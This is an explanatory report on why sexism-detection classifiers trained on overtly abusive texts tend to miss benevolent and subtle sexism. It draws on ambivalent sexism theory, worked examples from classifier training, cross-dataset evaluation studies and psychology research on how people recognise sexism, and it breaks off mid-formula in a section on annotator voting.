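# Why sexism detectors trained on overt abuse may miss subtle and benevolent sexism

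## Hostile and benevolent sexism, and how a detector is trained

A sexism detector is a program that classifies a text, usually a social media post, as sexist or not sexist. Platforms can use detectors to help human moderators, and researchers can use them to study sexist language in far more text than people could read. Most detectors learn from examples. People label thousands of texts by hand, and an algorithm looks for patterns that separate the two labels. The choice of training texts therefore strongly affects what a detector can recognise.

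Many of those texts are openly abusive, and a detector trained on them may miss sexism that sounds neutral or even kind. *When does a Compliment become Sexist?* (Jha and Mamidi, 2017) quotes a tweet of each kind. In one, a viewer of the Australian television contest *My Kitchen Rules* wrote of its female contestants: "Trying to find something pretty about these blonde idiots." The other says: "They're probably surprised at how smart you are, for a girl." A list of rude words would catch the first tweet but miss the second, where every word is harmless and "smart" is praise. The second is sexist because it assumes that girls are not usually smart.

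According to *Divided by discipline?*, a review of research from 2012 to 2022 by Dutta, Banducci and Camargo (2024), the field has mostly treated sexism as a kind of hate speech, relied on narrow yes-or-no definitions, and tended to overlook subtler forms. Social psychologists had drawn the missing distinction, between hostile and benevolent sexism, in the 1990s.

### Ambivalent sexism theory

Psychologists traditionally define prejudice as antipathy towards a group, but attitudes towards women fit that definition poorly. As Barreto and Doyle point out in *Benevolent and hostile sexism in a shifting global context*, people often describe women more favourably than men, but they praise women mainly for warmth and credit men with competence, which brings status. Men and women also form couples and depend on each other, which is unusual for a dominant and a subordinate group.

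Glick and Fiske (1996) proposed ambivalent sexism theory in *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory* to account for this mixture. The theory divides sexism into hostile and benevolent components. Hostile sexism is antipathy that includes contempt, blame and a wish to control. Benevolent sexism is an attitude that feels positive to the person who holds it but casts women as weak, pure or suited to restricted roles. Hostile sexism falls mainly on women who challenge traditional roles, such as professionally successful women, while benevolent sexism flatters women who keep to those roles, such as stay-at-home mothers.

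Hostile and benevolent sexism cover the same three areas: paternalism (men's authority over women), gender differentiation (the traits and roles that supposedly divide the sexes), and heterosexuality (men's dependence on women as partners). The table gives the hostile and benevolent belief in each area, with a paraphrase of the questionnaire statement that Barreto and Doyle use to illustrate it.

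| Area | Hostile side | Benevolent side |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalism | Men must defend their power over women. *Example: women try to gain power by controlling men.* | Men must protect women, even at the cost of women's freedom. *Example: men should cherish and protect women.* |
| Gender differentiation | Only men have the qualities that high-status positions need. *Example: women exaggerate their problems at work.* | Women have fine qualities, in matters that carry little status. *Example: women have a better moral sense than men.* |
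| Heterosexuality | Women use sexual attraction to manipulate men. *Example: once a man commits himself, a woman tries to keep him on a tight leash.* | Women complete men as romantic partners. *Example: every man should have a woman to adore.* |

People who agree with hostile statements tend to agree with benevolent ones too. *Gender and Sexual Orientation Differences in Sexist Attitudes Among Korean Adults* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites a comparison of 15,000 men and women in 19 countries that found the same two-part structure across cultures. But this correlation is between attitudes held by the same person, and a detector usually gets one short text at a time. A man who calls a colleague "smart for a girl" may well hold hostile views too, but his sentence doesn't express them.

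Psychologists class some sincere compliments and protective attitudes as sexism, alongside slurs, largely because of their consequences. Barreto and Doyle collect studies that link benevolent sexism to stereotypical career choices and lower confidence among women, and to a style of help at work that keeps women dependent and makes them look incompetent. They add that women report more lifetime experiences of benevolent than of hostile sexism, so a detector that misses the benevolent kind would be missing something common. On this evidence, good intentions are a weak defence of the attitude, but the evidence gives less guidance on whether any particular compliment is sexist.

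### The questionnaires

Glick and Fiske tested their theory with the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (ASI), which they validated in six studies with 2,250 respondents. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reprints all 22 ASI statements, eleven for each form of sexism. Respondents rate each statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with no neutral midpoint. One of the hostile statements is that women take offence too easily, and one of the benevolent statements is that a man should put a good woman on a pedestal.

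Six of the statements are worded so that agreeing with them means rejecting a sexist belief. For example, someone who agrees that women need not be rescued first in a disaster is rejecting a benevolent belief. The researcher reverses the answers to these six statements before scoring, so a 4 becomes a 1, and then averages the eleven answers for each type of sexism to get separate hostile and benevolent scores.

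The two halves of the ASI differ in structure. Leaper (2024), in *The development of ambivalent sexism*, reports that when Glick and Fiske analysed which answers rise and fall together, the benevolent items split into three groups, matching the three areas, while the hostile items formed a single block. A person can believe in chivalry without believing that women are purer than men. A detector could plausibly handle one of these beliefs and miss another, which is a reason for some caution with any single figure for "benevolent sexism". The single hostile block may partly reflect the questionnaire used, since Lee and Lee, with a 24-item inventory written for Korean society, found three groups on each side. Barreto and Doyle warn that the benevolent half of the ASI measures poorly among Latinx and African American respondents.

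Subtle sexism includes more than benevolent sexism. In *Sexism and Racism* (1995), Swim, Aikin and colleagues distinguished old-fashioned from modern sexist beliefs. Their Modern Sexism Scale measures the modern kind: denial that women still face discrimination, antagonism towards women's demands, and resentment of supposed special favours. One of the eight items in UC San Diego's copy of the scale contains no flattery or insult, only the opinion that government and the news media have lately shown more concern about the treatment of women than women's actual experiences warrant.

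### Attitude and wording

Research on sexism detection distinguishes hostile from benevolent sexism and overt from subtle sexism, but writers often merge the two distinctions. Hostile and benevolent describe attitudes, while overt and subtle, as this report uses the terms, describe wording. Overt sexism is recognisable from slurs, insults or threats in the text, and subtle sexism has no abusive wording.

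A hostile belief can be stated politely. For example, a profanity filter would not block "Men are better leaders than women." None of the eleven hostile statements in the ASI contains a slur, an insult or a threat, because Glick and Fiske wrote them for ordinary respondents to agree or disagree with. A detector that fails on these statements is therefore failing on subtle sexism, even though none of them is benevolent.

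In *Call me sexist, but*, Samory, Sen and colleagues (2021) had annotators judge a message's content and phrasing separately, and counted the message as sexist if either one was. The statement that women are inferior to men is sexist in content but civil in phrasing. A reply that merely calls a woman a bitch expresses no opinion about women in general, but its phrasing is sexist. A remark that a slut belongs in the kitchen is sexist in both content and phrasing. The labelling scheme also has a category for messages that are rude for reasons unrelated to sex, which a detector should not flag.

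Other work makes this distinction less clearly. Jha and Mamidi describe hostile sexism as "angry, harsh", which mixes attitude with tone, yet their examples include calm statements that women should stay at home and that women are incompetent at work. Psychologists' description of hostile sexism as "overtly negative" is also confusing, because they mean that the evaluation of women is plainly negative, whatever the wording.

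Sexism is called subtle here when no single word marks it as sexist, so a detector has to work out what the sentence asserts. This includes flat assertions that women are inferior, which few people would ordinarily call subtle. Benevolent sexism is nearly always subtle in this sense. Hostile sexism can be overt or subtle, so comparing hostile with benevolent texts amounts to comparing overt with subtle ones only if the hostile texts are abusive.

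### How a detector learns

To build a detector, researchers collect texts, often by searching a platform for chosen words or phrases, and have people label each one. They then fit a model to most of the labelled texts and test it on the rest. Samory and colleagues used five annotators per text and called a text sexist when at least three of them did. They put 70 per cent of the texts into a training set and 30 per cent into a test set, and repeated the random split five times so that the results would depend less on any one split.

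Fitting is easiest to see in logistic regression, the simplest of the models they trained. It gives every word a numerical weight, positive if the word points towards the label "sexist" and negative if it points away. For a new text the model adds up the weights of the words present, plus a constant, to get a score *s*, and turns the score into a probability with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

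Suppose the constant is −1, "blonde" has a weight of 0.8 and "idiots" 1.7, and the other words count for nothing. The cooking-show tweet scores 1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82, and the detector flags it. If "smart" has a weight of −0.3 and "girl" 0.6, the backhanded compliment scores −0.7. That gives about 0.33, and the tweet passes. (Real systems also scale each word by how often it occurs and how rare it is elsewhere.)

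Training sets the weights entirely from the labelled examples. It starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Nobody gives the detector a definition of sexism except through the labels.

Newer models make more use of word order and context. BERT, a language model from Google, first learns general patterns of English from a very large body of text. Samory and colleagues then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on their labelled examples, in three passes. Such a model can in principle treat "for a girl" differently in "smart for a girl" and "a present for a girl". A model that only adds up word weights can tell these phrases apart only by their other words. Whether BERT learns the distinction depends on whether it helps the model label the training examples correctly.

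### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 texts, of which 100 are sexist, 80 of them overtly and 20 subtly. A detector produces these results:

| Text | Flagged as sexist | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overtly sexist | 72 | 8 |
| Subtly sexist | 4 | 16 |
| Not sexist | 19 | 881 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are sexist. The detector flagged 95 texts and was right about 76, so its precision is 0.80. Recall is the share of sexist texts that the detector flagged. It flagged 76 out of 100, so its recall is 0.76. The 24 sexist texts it missed are false negatives, and the 19 texts it wrongly flagged are false positives.

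The two measures pull against each other. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall and terrible precision, and one that flags only the single most blatant insult has the reverse. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In this example, the F1 for the "sexist" category is 0.78. A detector needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. The same calculation for the "not sexist" category gives 0.98. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two scores, 0.88.

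Researchers prefer macro-F1 to accuracy because sexist texts are usually a minority. A program that never flagged anything would be right on 900 of these 1,000 texts, an accuracy of 90 per cent, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.47.

This detector missed 16 of the 20 subtle texts, yet its macro-F1 of 0.88 would look respectable in a published table. Its recall is 0.90 on overt sexism and 0.20 on subtle sexism. The gap barely affects the overall score because overt texts outnumber subtle ones four to one in the test set. If the proportions were reversed, the same detector would score poorly. Only recall broken down by type measures the gap directly. Precision cannot be broken down this way for a two-category detector, because a harmless text flagged by mistake belongs to no type of sexism.

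### Generalising to another dataset

The test set in this procedure comes from the same collection as the training set. The two sets share a period, a platform, a search method and usually annotators, so a score on the test set measures in-domain performance, and a model can score well by learning patterns that hold nowhere else. In the hostile tweets that Jha and Mamidi analysed, the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules* and the name Kat were among the most frequent words. Large positive weights on those words would help a model classify more tweets from the same collection, but not posts about politics or football, or the statements of the ASI.

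Such a word is a spurious cue because it predicts the label in one dataset but is not what makes a text sexist. Researchers test how much a detector relies on such cues by measuring cross-dataset transfer, which means training it on one dataset and testing it on another. A detector generalises to the extent that its performance holds up on the second dataset.

The score can also fall for more mundane reasons. The second set of annotators may have used a different definition of sexism, so that the detector is marked wrong for agreeing with the first set. A smaller share of sexist texts can also lower the score. If the detector in the example were tested on 1,000 texts of which only 10 were sexist, with the same recall and rate of false alarms, it would catch about 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 21 others. Its precision would fall from 0.80 to about 0.27 without any change to the detector.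 Samory and colleagues avoided this second problem by balancing the two categories in training and testing.

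## The theoretical argument: what a model can learn from overt examples

A detector may fail on a second dataset because it never learned what makes a text sexist, only what the sexist texts in its training set had in common. The argument that this happens to detectors trained on overt sexism has five steps:

1. Training adjusts a classifier until its outputs match the labels. Any feature that separates the two classes in the training texts will do, whether or not it makes a text sexist.
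2. If most of the sexist training texts contain slurs or insults, and few of the other texts do, abusive wording alone predicts most of the labels.
3. A classifier that has learned the wording makes few errors, so there is little left to push it towards the beliefs behind the words, such as the belief that women are less capable than men.
4. Benevolent sexism expresses some of the same beliefs without the wording.
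5. The classifier is therefore likely to miss benevolent sexism.

Steps 1 and 4 follow almost directly from how training works and what "benevolent" means. Steps 2 and 3 are less certain. Step 2 is a claim about particular datasets and may not hold for all of them. Step 3 describes a tendency, since a model could learn the belief as well as the wording.

The arithmetic of logistic regression makes step 3 easier to see. In the simplest form of training, the model reads one text at a time and changes the weight of each word in it by

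change = η × (y − p),

where y is 1 for a sexist text and 0 for any other, p is the probability the model gave, and η is a small constant that sets the pace. Suppose the training set includes the sexist tweet "Women are too stupid to lead." Early on, with p at 0.5, "stupid" and "lead" both gain 0.5η. But "stupid" turns up in hundreds of other sexist tweets, while "lead" is rare and also appears in harmless tweets about football scores, which push its weight back down. Before long "stupid" is enough to bring p to 0.98, and each further reading of the tweet moves "lead" by only 0.02η. The tweet contains a belief about women and leadership, but the model gets the label right without it.

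Larger networks behave similarly. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a "shortcut" as a rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. A person would have used shape, but both rules fit the training pictures equally well. Geirhos and colleagues partly attribute the result to the usual measure of training error, which encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

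An insult aimed at women does make a text sexist, so abusive wording differs from the position of a star. A closer parallel is another of their examples, in which networks recognise animals mainly by skin texture and so classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Texture is good evidence of what an animal is, but the networks mistakenly treat it as the whole definition.

### Four mechanisms

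The five steps describe one way a detector can fail, but at least four mechanisms could make it miss benevolent sexism: missing examples, spurious cues, reversed sentiment and wrong labels. They need different remedies, and all four can occur in one dataset.

The simplest problem is missing examples. A model that has seen no benevolent sexism has had no chance to connect "delicate" or "protect" with the label "sexist", and hostile examples are a poor substitute. In *Implicitly Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) compare two stereotypes, that Asian children are intelligent and that all Asian people lie. The sentences differ in meaning, sentiment and grammar, so a classifier trained on the first is unlikely to put the second in the same category. Even when a text contains both open abuse and a stereotype, a model may learn only the abuse. Their example is a post that calls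 Jews "sneaky" and also alleges that they control the world through banking. A classifier tends to pick up the abusive word because it is the easier clue. Wiegand and colleagues suggest removing such words before training, leaving only the stereotype.

Spurious cues come from the way researchers gather texts. In one large collection that Wiegand and colleagues examined, 67 per cent of the posts mentioning women were abusive, so a model trained on it could learn to treat any mention of women as a sign of abuse. Such cues cause false alarms. Grosz and Conde-Cespedes (2020), in *Automatic Detection of Sexist Statements Commonly Used at the Workplace*, found that even their best model flagged too many sentences containing "women and men", a phrase that often introduces a sexist comparison but can also introduce a remark about who will like a product. Spurious cues can also make a detector look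 more capable than it is. If "football" predicts sexism in a dataset, the model will catch a condescending tweet about female football commentators because of that word, but miss the same condescension about female surgeons.

Benevolent sexism lacks the hostile cues of overt abuse, and it also consists largely of warm words, which mislead a model trained on that abuse. In a dataset where sexism is nearly always angry, warm words appear mostly in harmless texts, so the model learns to treat them as signs of harmlessness. Praise then cancels out evidence of sexism. Samory and colleagues trained a model in which "love" and "happy" were among the words pointing most strongly away from "sexist". That association is sensible for hostile tweets, but it makes the model worse at detecting compliments that rest on stereotypes than it would be with no sentiment information at all.

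Wrong labels are the most damaging in principle. If annotators overlook benevolent sexism, or work from a definition that leaves it out, any benevolent texts they meet go into the "not sexist" class. Training then pushes the weights of "protect" and "cherish" down on the very texts where they should go up, and collecting more data in the same way strengthens the error. (The labels are wrong by the psychologists' definition, though they may be right by the annotators' own.)

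Samory and colleagues relabelled about 700 tweets from the non-sexist class of a widely used dataset by Waseem and Hovy, and judged only 8 to be sexist. At that rate, the whole class of nearly 8,000 tweets would contain about 90. Even this small share could affect how a model classifies benevolent sexism, because the effect depends more on how many similar tweets are labelled "sexist". If there are only a handful, the 90 could outweigh them. The number of benevolent tweets could be lower than 90, since some of the 8 may be sexist in other ways, or higher, if the annotators overlooked benevolent sexism.

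### A worked example

In this invented example, a logistic regression detector has a constant of −1.5 and weights of +0.5 for "women", +2.0 for "stupid", −0.8 for "cherished" and 0 for every other word. The formula from the previous section turns the scores into probabilities.

| Sentence | Score | Probability of "sexist" |
|---|---|---|
| Women are stupid. | −1.5 + 0.5 + 2.0 = 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Women are delicate. | −1.5 + 0.5 = −1.0 | 0.27 |
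| The bus is late. | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Women should be cherished. | −1.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = −1.8 | 0.14 |
| The women cherished their week in Rome. | −1.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = −1.8 | 0.14 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags only the first sentence. The stereotype in "Women are delicate" adds nothing to the score because "delicate" has a weight of 0, as it would if training examples were missing. "Women should be cherished" scores even lower. It would also have scored 0.27 if "cherished" had a weight of 0, but the word's negative weight puts the sentence below the one about the bus.

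Lowering the threshold would not fix the detector. To catch "Women should be cherished", the threshold would have to drop to 0.14, and the detector would then also flag the sentences about the late bus and the holiday in Rome. The holiday sentence has exactly the same score as "Women should be cherished", so no threshold can separate them. Raising the weight of "cherished" doesn't help either, because both scores rise together.

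The two sentences differ in a way that word weights can't express. One says how people should treat women in general, and the other reports what some particular women did. A model that reads words in context could represent that difference, but it will learn to do so only if the training data contains both kinds of sentence with different labels. *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach*, by Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer, sets up this kind of contrast for hostile remarks by pairing sentences such as "Muslims contaminate our planet" with sentences such as "Muslims despise terrorism". Both are negative in tone, so a model can't use tone to tell them apart. For benevolent sexism, the equivalent would be to pair sexist praise with harmless praise.

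The weight of −0.8 on "cherished" could come from harmless texts about treasured memories (reversed sentiment) or from benevolently sexist tweets that annotators labeled as not sexist (wrong labels). We can only tell which by checking the training texts. A spurious cue would be easier to notice. If "football" had a weight of +1.5, "Women enjoy football" would score 0.5, and the detector would flag it as sexist with a probability of 0.62.

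### Explicit and implicit abuse

Researchers who study abusive language in general have tested parts of the argument. They call abuse explicit if it contains unmistakably abusive words and implicit if it does not, which roughly matches the distinction between overt and subtle sexism. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) counted how many of the abusive texts in each of six datasets contained at least one word from a lexicon of abusive words. They then trained the same simple classifier on each dataset separately and tested each version on all six.

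The table shows how a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments performed on the other five datasets. The third column gives the in-domain score for comparison. In the Wikipedia data, 77 per cent of the abusive texts contain a word from the lexicon.

| Test dataset | Abusive texts with a lexicon word | In-domain macro-F1 | Macro-F1 after training on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta (Twitter) | 76% | 0.87 | 0.86 |
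| Razavi (mixed sources) | 65% | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Warner (mixed sources) | 51% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Waseem (Twitter) | 44% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | 33% | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The Wikipedia classifier performs almost as well on a Twitter dataset that is as explicit as its training data, but far worse on the three datasets with the most implicit abuse. This supports the argument but doesn't settle it, because the datasets also differ in platform, topic and definition of abuse, and the scores don't separate explicit from implicit texts.

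The Waseem dataset, which comes from Waseem and Hovy's collection of sexist and racist tweets, is the exception. Fewer than half of its abusive tweets contain a lexicon word, so abusive wording can't predict most of the labels, and step 2 as stated fails for this dataset. Yet the in-domain score is 0.80, well above what the low share of explicit abuse would suggest.

Wiegand and colleagues traced the high score to topic. The words most strongly associated with abuse in the dataset include "commentator", "football" and "announcer", because the search had turned up many tweets about women commenting on football. The trained classifier flagged 70 per cent of 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport, though at most 5 per cent were abusive. Removing 25 topic words from the data lowered the in-domain score from 0.80 to 0.75. In addition, more than 70 per cent of the sexist tweets came from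 two accounts, so the classifier could do well by recognising two people's writing.

The argument therefore needs a small amendment. Step 2 holds whenever an easy feature predicts the labels, whether that feature is an insult, a topic or an author. A model trained on a dataset with few slurs may still not learn to detect subtle sexism.

ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) reviewed existing hate speech datasets in *Latent Hatred* and found that most leaned towards explicit abuse because their makers had started by searching for hateful words or phrases. In two of the datasets, around 70 per cent of the hateful texts contained an expletive. For their own dataset, ElSherief and colleagues gathered tweets from prominent American hate groups, filtered out those that contained known slurs or swear words or that an existing classifier flagged as offensive, and had people label a sample of the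 rest. The labellers found 4,909 implicitly hateful tweets and 933 explicitly hateful ones. Because of the filtering, these numbers can't show which form is more common on Twitter, but they do show that researchers can find plenty of implicit hate when they look for it.

Implicit hate is still an imperfect proxy for benevolent sexism. ElSherief and colleagues define implicit hate as coded or indirect language that disparages a group, through devices such as sarcasm and metaphor. Such language disguises hostility, whereas a man who sincerely believes that women need protecting may say so outright and feel no hostility. A detector that had become good at recognizing disguised hostility could therefore still miss his statement.

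Datasets of implicit abuse contain few examples that would help a detector recognise abuse expressed in positive terms. In *Oddballs and Misfits*, Wiegand and Ruppenhofer (2024) examined abuse of identity groups in a collection merged from seven earlier datasets and found that only 5 per cent of the abusive texts lacked negative sentiment. Adding implicit abuse to a training set might therefore improve a detector's recall on politely stated contempt without improving its recall on positively worded abuse.

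### What pretrained models already know

The weakest point of the argument so far is that it treats a detector as if it began with no knowledge of language. During pretraining, before any fine-tuning, BERT and its successors were trained on a great many sentences about women, men, motherhood, chivalry and leadership. They may therefore already represent stereotypes that a detector based on a word list would have to learn from scratch. Samory and colleagues suggest that BERT's knowledge of related words lets it connect "fragile" with "delicate" as expressions of one stereotype. If so, fine-tuning on a few hundred insults might be enough for the model to use a concept it has already partly learned, and that concept could cover cases unlike the examples.

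Earlier models also gained from pretraining. Grosz and Conde-Cespedes trained a network on about 1,100 workplace remarks, many of them subtle. Its F1 was 0.76 with random initial word representations and 0.88 with GloVe representations, which are computed from how often words appear together in a large body of text. A version of GloVe with reduced gender associations gave 0.87. Knowledge of language clearly helped, but stereotypes in the word representations apparently contributed little. All of these scores are in-domain, so they don't show how well the network would detect sexism in other kinds of text.

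*Oddballs and Misfits* contains stronger evidence for the objection. Wiegand and Ruppenhofer studied sentences that present a group as odd without saying anything openly negative, such as a claim that its members don't use banks. They built a training set of sentences about an unnamed "they", half describing unusual behaviour and half describing normal behaviour in very similar words. Logistic regression scored 0.49 on held-out sentences, which is no better than guessing. BERT scored 0.69 on the same data, and DeBERTa, a newer model with more pretraining, scored 0.83. All three were trained on the same labels, so the gap in scores must come from differences between the models, such as their pretraining.

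DeBERTa's training on sentences about an unspecified "they" also carried over to sentences about women. The researchers replaced "they" with "women" and asked women to judge which of the resulting sentences were sexist. DeBERTa scored 0.70 on this test, against 0.79 for a single human judge, even though it had seen no labelled sentences about women.

The transfer in these experiments depended on removing easy cues. Wiegand and Ruppenhofer wrote each normal sentence to resemble an odd one, and replaced sentences where a word such as "rarely" gave the label away. In a comparison version, GPT-4 wrote the normal sentences and nobody removed the cues. Logistic regression scored 0.80 on that version, up from 0.49, and BERT scored 0.82. When counting words works that well, a high score for BERT is no evidence that it has learned the concept.

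They also fine-tuned DeBERTa on the merged collection of seven implicit-abuse datasets, then tested it on the sentences about women. It scored 0.59, compared with 0.70 after training on the sentences about "they". Both versions started from the same pretrained model and so had the same prior knowledge, but the labelled examples determined how much they used it. However, most of these sentences are not benevolent sexism. Many describe harmless oddities, and the researchers note that their classifier cannot detect a familiar stereotype, such as women usually preparing the food.

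Work on shortcuts supports a similar reading. Geirhos and colleagues cite a study in which BERT did better than chance at choosing the right line of argument just by detecting the word "not", and they conclude that pretraining had not solved the problem. Later models seem less prone to it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for surface patterns that predict a dataset's labels, edited them out of texts while keeping the meaning, and checked whether a model's predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they tested when judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. RoBERTa, a variant with more pretraining, relied on six. On a sentiment task, they found no pattern that the models relied on. So a cue's presence in a dataset doesn't prove that a given model uses it. Wiegand and colleagues' test on new football tweets was valuable because it measured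 the classifier's behaviour as well as the data.

A model can also reproduce a stereotype without classifying it as sexist. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) reports that language models reproduce a well-known human bias in women's favour. A model that has learned the stereotype that women are morally finer than men might well represent "women have a purer moral sense" accurately, but it might also treat the sentence as an ordinary truth. It would need labels or instructions to classify the sentence as sexist.

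Researchers can also give a model instructions instead of training it on labelled examples. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) gives a language model written definitions of hostile and benevolent sexism, each with three sub-types, and asks it to decide separately whether a speech contains each one. The five-step argument doesn't apply here, since there is no skewed set of labelled examples. It does apply to classifiers trained on labelled texts, where the difficulty has persisted through several generations of models. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) still describes reliable performance across datasets as hard to achieve for implicit hate.

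### What each mechanism predicts

All four mechanisms lead to missed benevolent sexism, so low recall on benevolent texts can't show which of them is responsible. They differ in their other predictions.

| Mechanism | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing examples | Recall on benevolent sexism rises when researchers add benevolent examples, most of all for the beliefs in those examples. | A detector trained only on overt sexism finds benevolent sexism nearly as well as overt sexism. |
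| Spurious cues | Scores fall on a second dataset for overt and subtle sexism alike, and harmless texts containing the cue cause false alarms. | Editing the cue out of a text leaves the prediction unchanged. |
| Reversed sentiment | Benevolent texts get lower scores than equally polite hostile ones, and adding praise to a sexist text lowers its score. | The detector misses polite hostile sexism just as often as benevolent sexism. |
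| Wrong labels | Correcting the labels in the "not sexist" class raises recall with no new texts, while more data labelled in the old way does not. | A careful recheck of that class finds very few benevolent texts. |

Politely worded hostile sexism, such as "Men are better leaders than women," is a particularly useful comparison because it has neither abusive wording nor warmth. If a detector misses it as often as it misses benevolent sexism, the lack of abusive wording is probably the main cause, and the warmth of benevolent sexism adds little. If the detector catches it but misses benevolent sexism, reversed sentiment or wrong labels become more likely explanations. Comparing benevolent sexism with slurs can't separate these explanations, because the two differ in both wording and tone.

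If pretraining gives a model concepts beyond those in the overt examples it is later trained on, a stronger model should find more benevolent sexism than a weaker one trained on the same examples. It should also keep that advantage on a second dataset, where cues learned from the first no longer help.

Adding examples of benevolent sexism to the training data would raise the weight of words like "cherished". Recall would then improve whether the detector originally missed benevolent sexism because of missing examples, reversed sentiment or wrong labels. It would improve even if the detector had only learned to flag compliments. The test set therefore needs harmless praise of women as well as sexist praise, so that if the detector flags every compliment, the loss in precision offsets the gain in recall.

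## How people recognise and label benevolent sexism

To test a detector on both harmless and sexist praise, researchers need people who can tell the two apart. Most annotators are ordinary readers, and psychologists have found that ordinary people notice hostile sexism more readily than benevolent sexism. When annotators label benevolently sexist texts as harmless, a detector trained on those labels learns to miss such texts.

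### Why people miss it

Glick and Fiske found with the ASI that hostile and benevolent attitudes tend to go together in the same person. *Flattering to Deceive* (Hopkins-Doyle, Sutton and colleagues, 2018) points to a similar pattern between countries, which Glick and colleagues reported in 2000. Women endorsed benevolent sexism more in countries where men endorsed hostile sexism more.

Observers tend to assume that someone who holds benevolent sexist attitudes is less likely to hold hostile ones. Hopkins-Doyle and colleagues describe a 1998 study in which Kilianski and Rudman showed women the dating profiles of a hostile sexist and a benevolent sexist. The women thought it unlikely that both profiles described the same man. In 2014, Rudman and Fetterolf asked people to estimate how strongly others held each kind of attitude, and the estimates correlated negatively. In a 2010 study by Bohner,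 Ahlborn and Steiner, however, women rated the profile of a man with both attitudes as the most typical of those they saw. But people could think such men are common and still believe that a chivalrous man is less likely than others to be hostile.

In Barreto and Ellemers (2005), participants liked benevolent sexists more than hostile ones and considered them less sexist. Liking someone seems to make their sexism harder to recognise, and Hopkins-Doyle and colleagues tested this more directly. In two experiments, with 296 and 361 participants, they described some men as high in benevolent sexism. Participants saw these men as warm, and inferred that they were less hostile towards women and more supportive of gender equality. In fact, men who are higher in benevolent sexism tend to be more hostile towards women and less supportive of gender equality. In a further experiment with 211 people,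 the researchers varied how warm the men's attitudes towards women were. Participants judged men with warm attitudes to be higher in benevolent sexism than men with cold attitudes, but lower in the other attitudes that usually accompany it.

Hopkins-Doyle and colleagues found that women recalled more benevolent than hostile sexism but protested against it less often, because they saw it as warm. The researchers also coded reports on the Everyday Sexism Project, a website where people describe sexism they have encountered, and found that few concerned benevolent sexism. A training set built from user complaints would probably also contain few examples of it.

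A more recent survey of 220 people in New Zealand, Montesclaros's *When Is Sexism Seen as Sexist?*, used written scenes instead of descriptions of men. Every participant responded to hostile, benevolent and neutral scenes. They recognised hostile sexism more readily than benevolent sexism, and they rated hostile behaviour as more sexist when a man did it than when a woman did. Participants' ideological beliefs also predicted how well they recognised sexism. Montesclaros suggests that people often picture a sexist as a hostile man, which fits neither a kind man nor a woman. *Narrow Prototypes and Neglected Victims*, by Goh, Bandt-Law and colleagues, reports eleven preregistered experiments with about 4,065 participants and traces the neglect of some victims of sexual harassment to a similarly narrow picture of women.

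Unlike the people in these studies, annotators usually judge a text rather than a man, and they know they are looking for sexism, which should make them more alert. But they may have little to judge by except a friendly tone. The psychological evidence gives good reason to expect annotators to miss more benevolent texts than hostile ones, but it doesn't show how many more.

### Harm without recognition

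An experiment by Dardenne, Dumont and Bollier (2007) suggests that benevolent sexism can be damaging even when people don't notice it. In-Mind's *Just a compliment?* describes the design. Women went through an application for a job in an all-male workplace, and during the interview the recruiter made a hostile, benevolent or neutral remark. The hostile recruiter complained about rules that made him hire members of the "weaker sex". The benevolent recruiter said the applicant's future colleagues all agreed that the workplace would benefit from a woman's morality and refined taste. Each applicant then took a pre-employment test.

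The women who heard the hostile remark recognised it as sexist, wanted to prove the recruiter wrong, and did as well as those who heard the neutral one. The women who heard the benevolent remark did significantly worse. The hostile and benevolent remarks made the applicants equally uncomfortable, but only the hostile one gave them an obvious person to blame. After the benevolent remark they doubted themselves, which interfered with their concentration.

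Hopkins-Doyle and colleagues cite work by Vescio and colleagues (2005) that also links exposure to benevolent sexism with lower cognitive performance. In-Mind cites a 2018 study by Kahalon, Shnabel and Becker in which reminders of positive stereotypes, such as women's sensitivity, lowered women's mathematics scores. These studies support the general idea but do not exactly repeat the job interview experiment. In-Mind attributes the effect to people expecting warmth and competence to trade off, so that praise for one implies a lack of the other. Women who hear a man endorse a positive stereotype about them expect him to hold negative ones as well.

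Hopkins-Doyle and colleagues review further evidence that exposure to benevolent sexism can make women more dissatisfied with their bodies and less inclined to seek changes in gender relations. They also report that people who endorse it are more likely to oppose abortion and to want to stop pregnant women from making choices that might carry some risk for the fetus. These last two findings are correlations between attitudes, so they are weaker evidence of harm than the experiments.

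In the interview study, applicants' discomfort did not always match their recognition of sexism, which matters for annotation. Annotators told to judge whether a remark is insulting would flag the hostile recruiter's remark and miss the benevolent recruiter's, which lowered the applicants' scores more.

### What happens when annotators vote

Researchers often settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote, which exaggerates any tendency that the annotators share. Suppose that each annotator has a 0.9 chance of recognising a hostile text and a 0.4 chance of recognising a benevolent one, and that they judge independently. (Both numbers are invented.) If the chance of recognition is *r*, the chance that at least two of three annotators call the text sexist is

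r³ + 3r²(1 − r).

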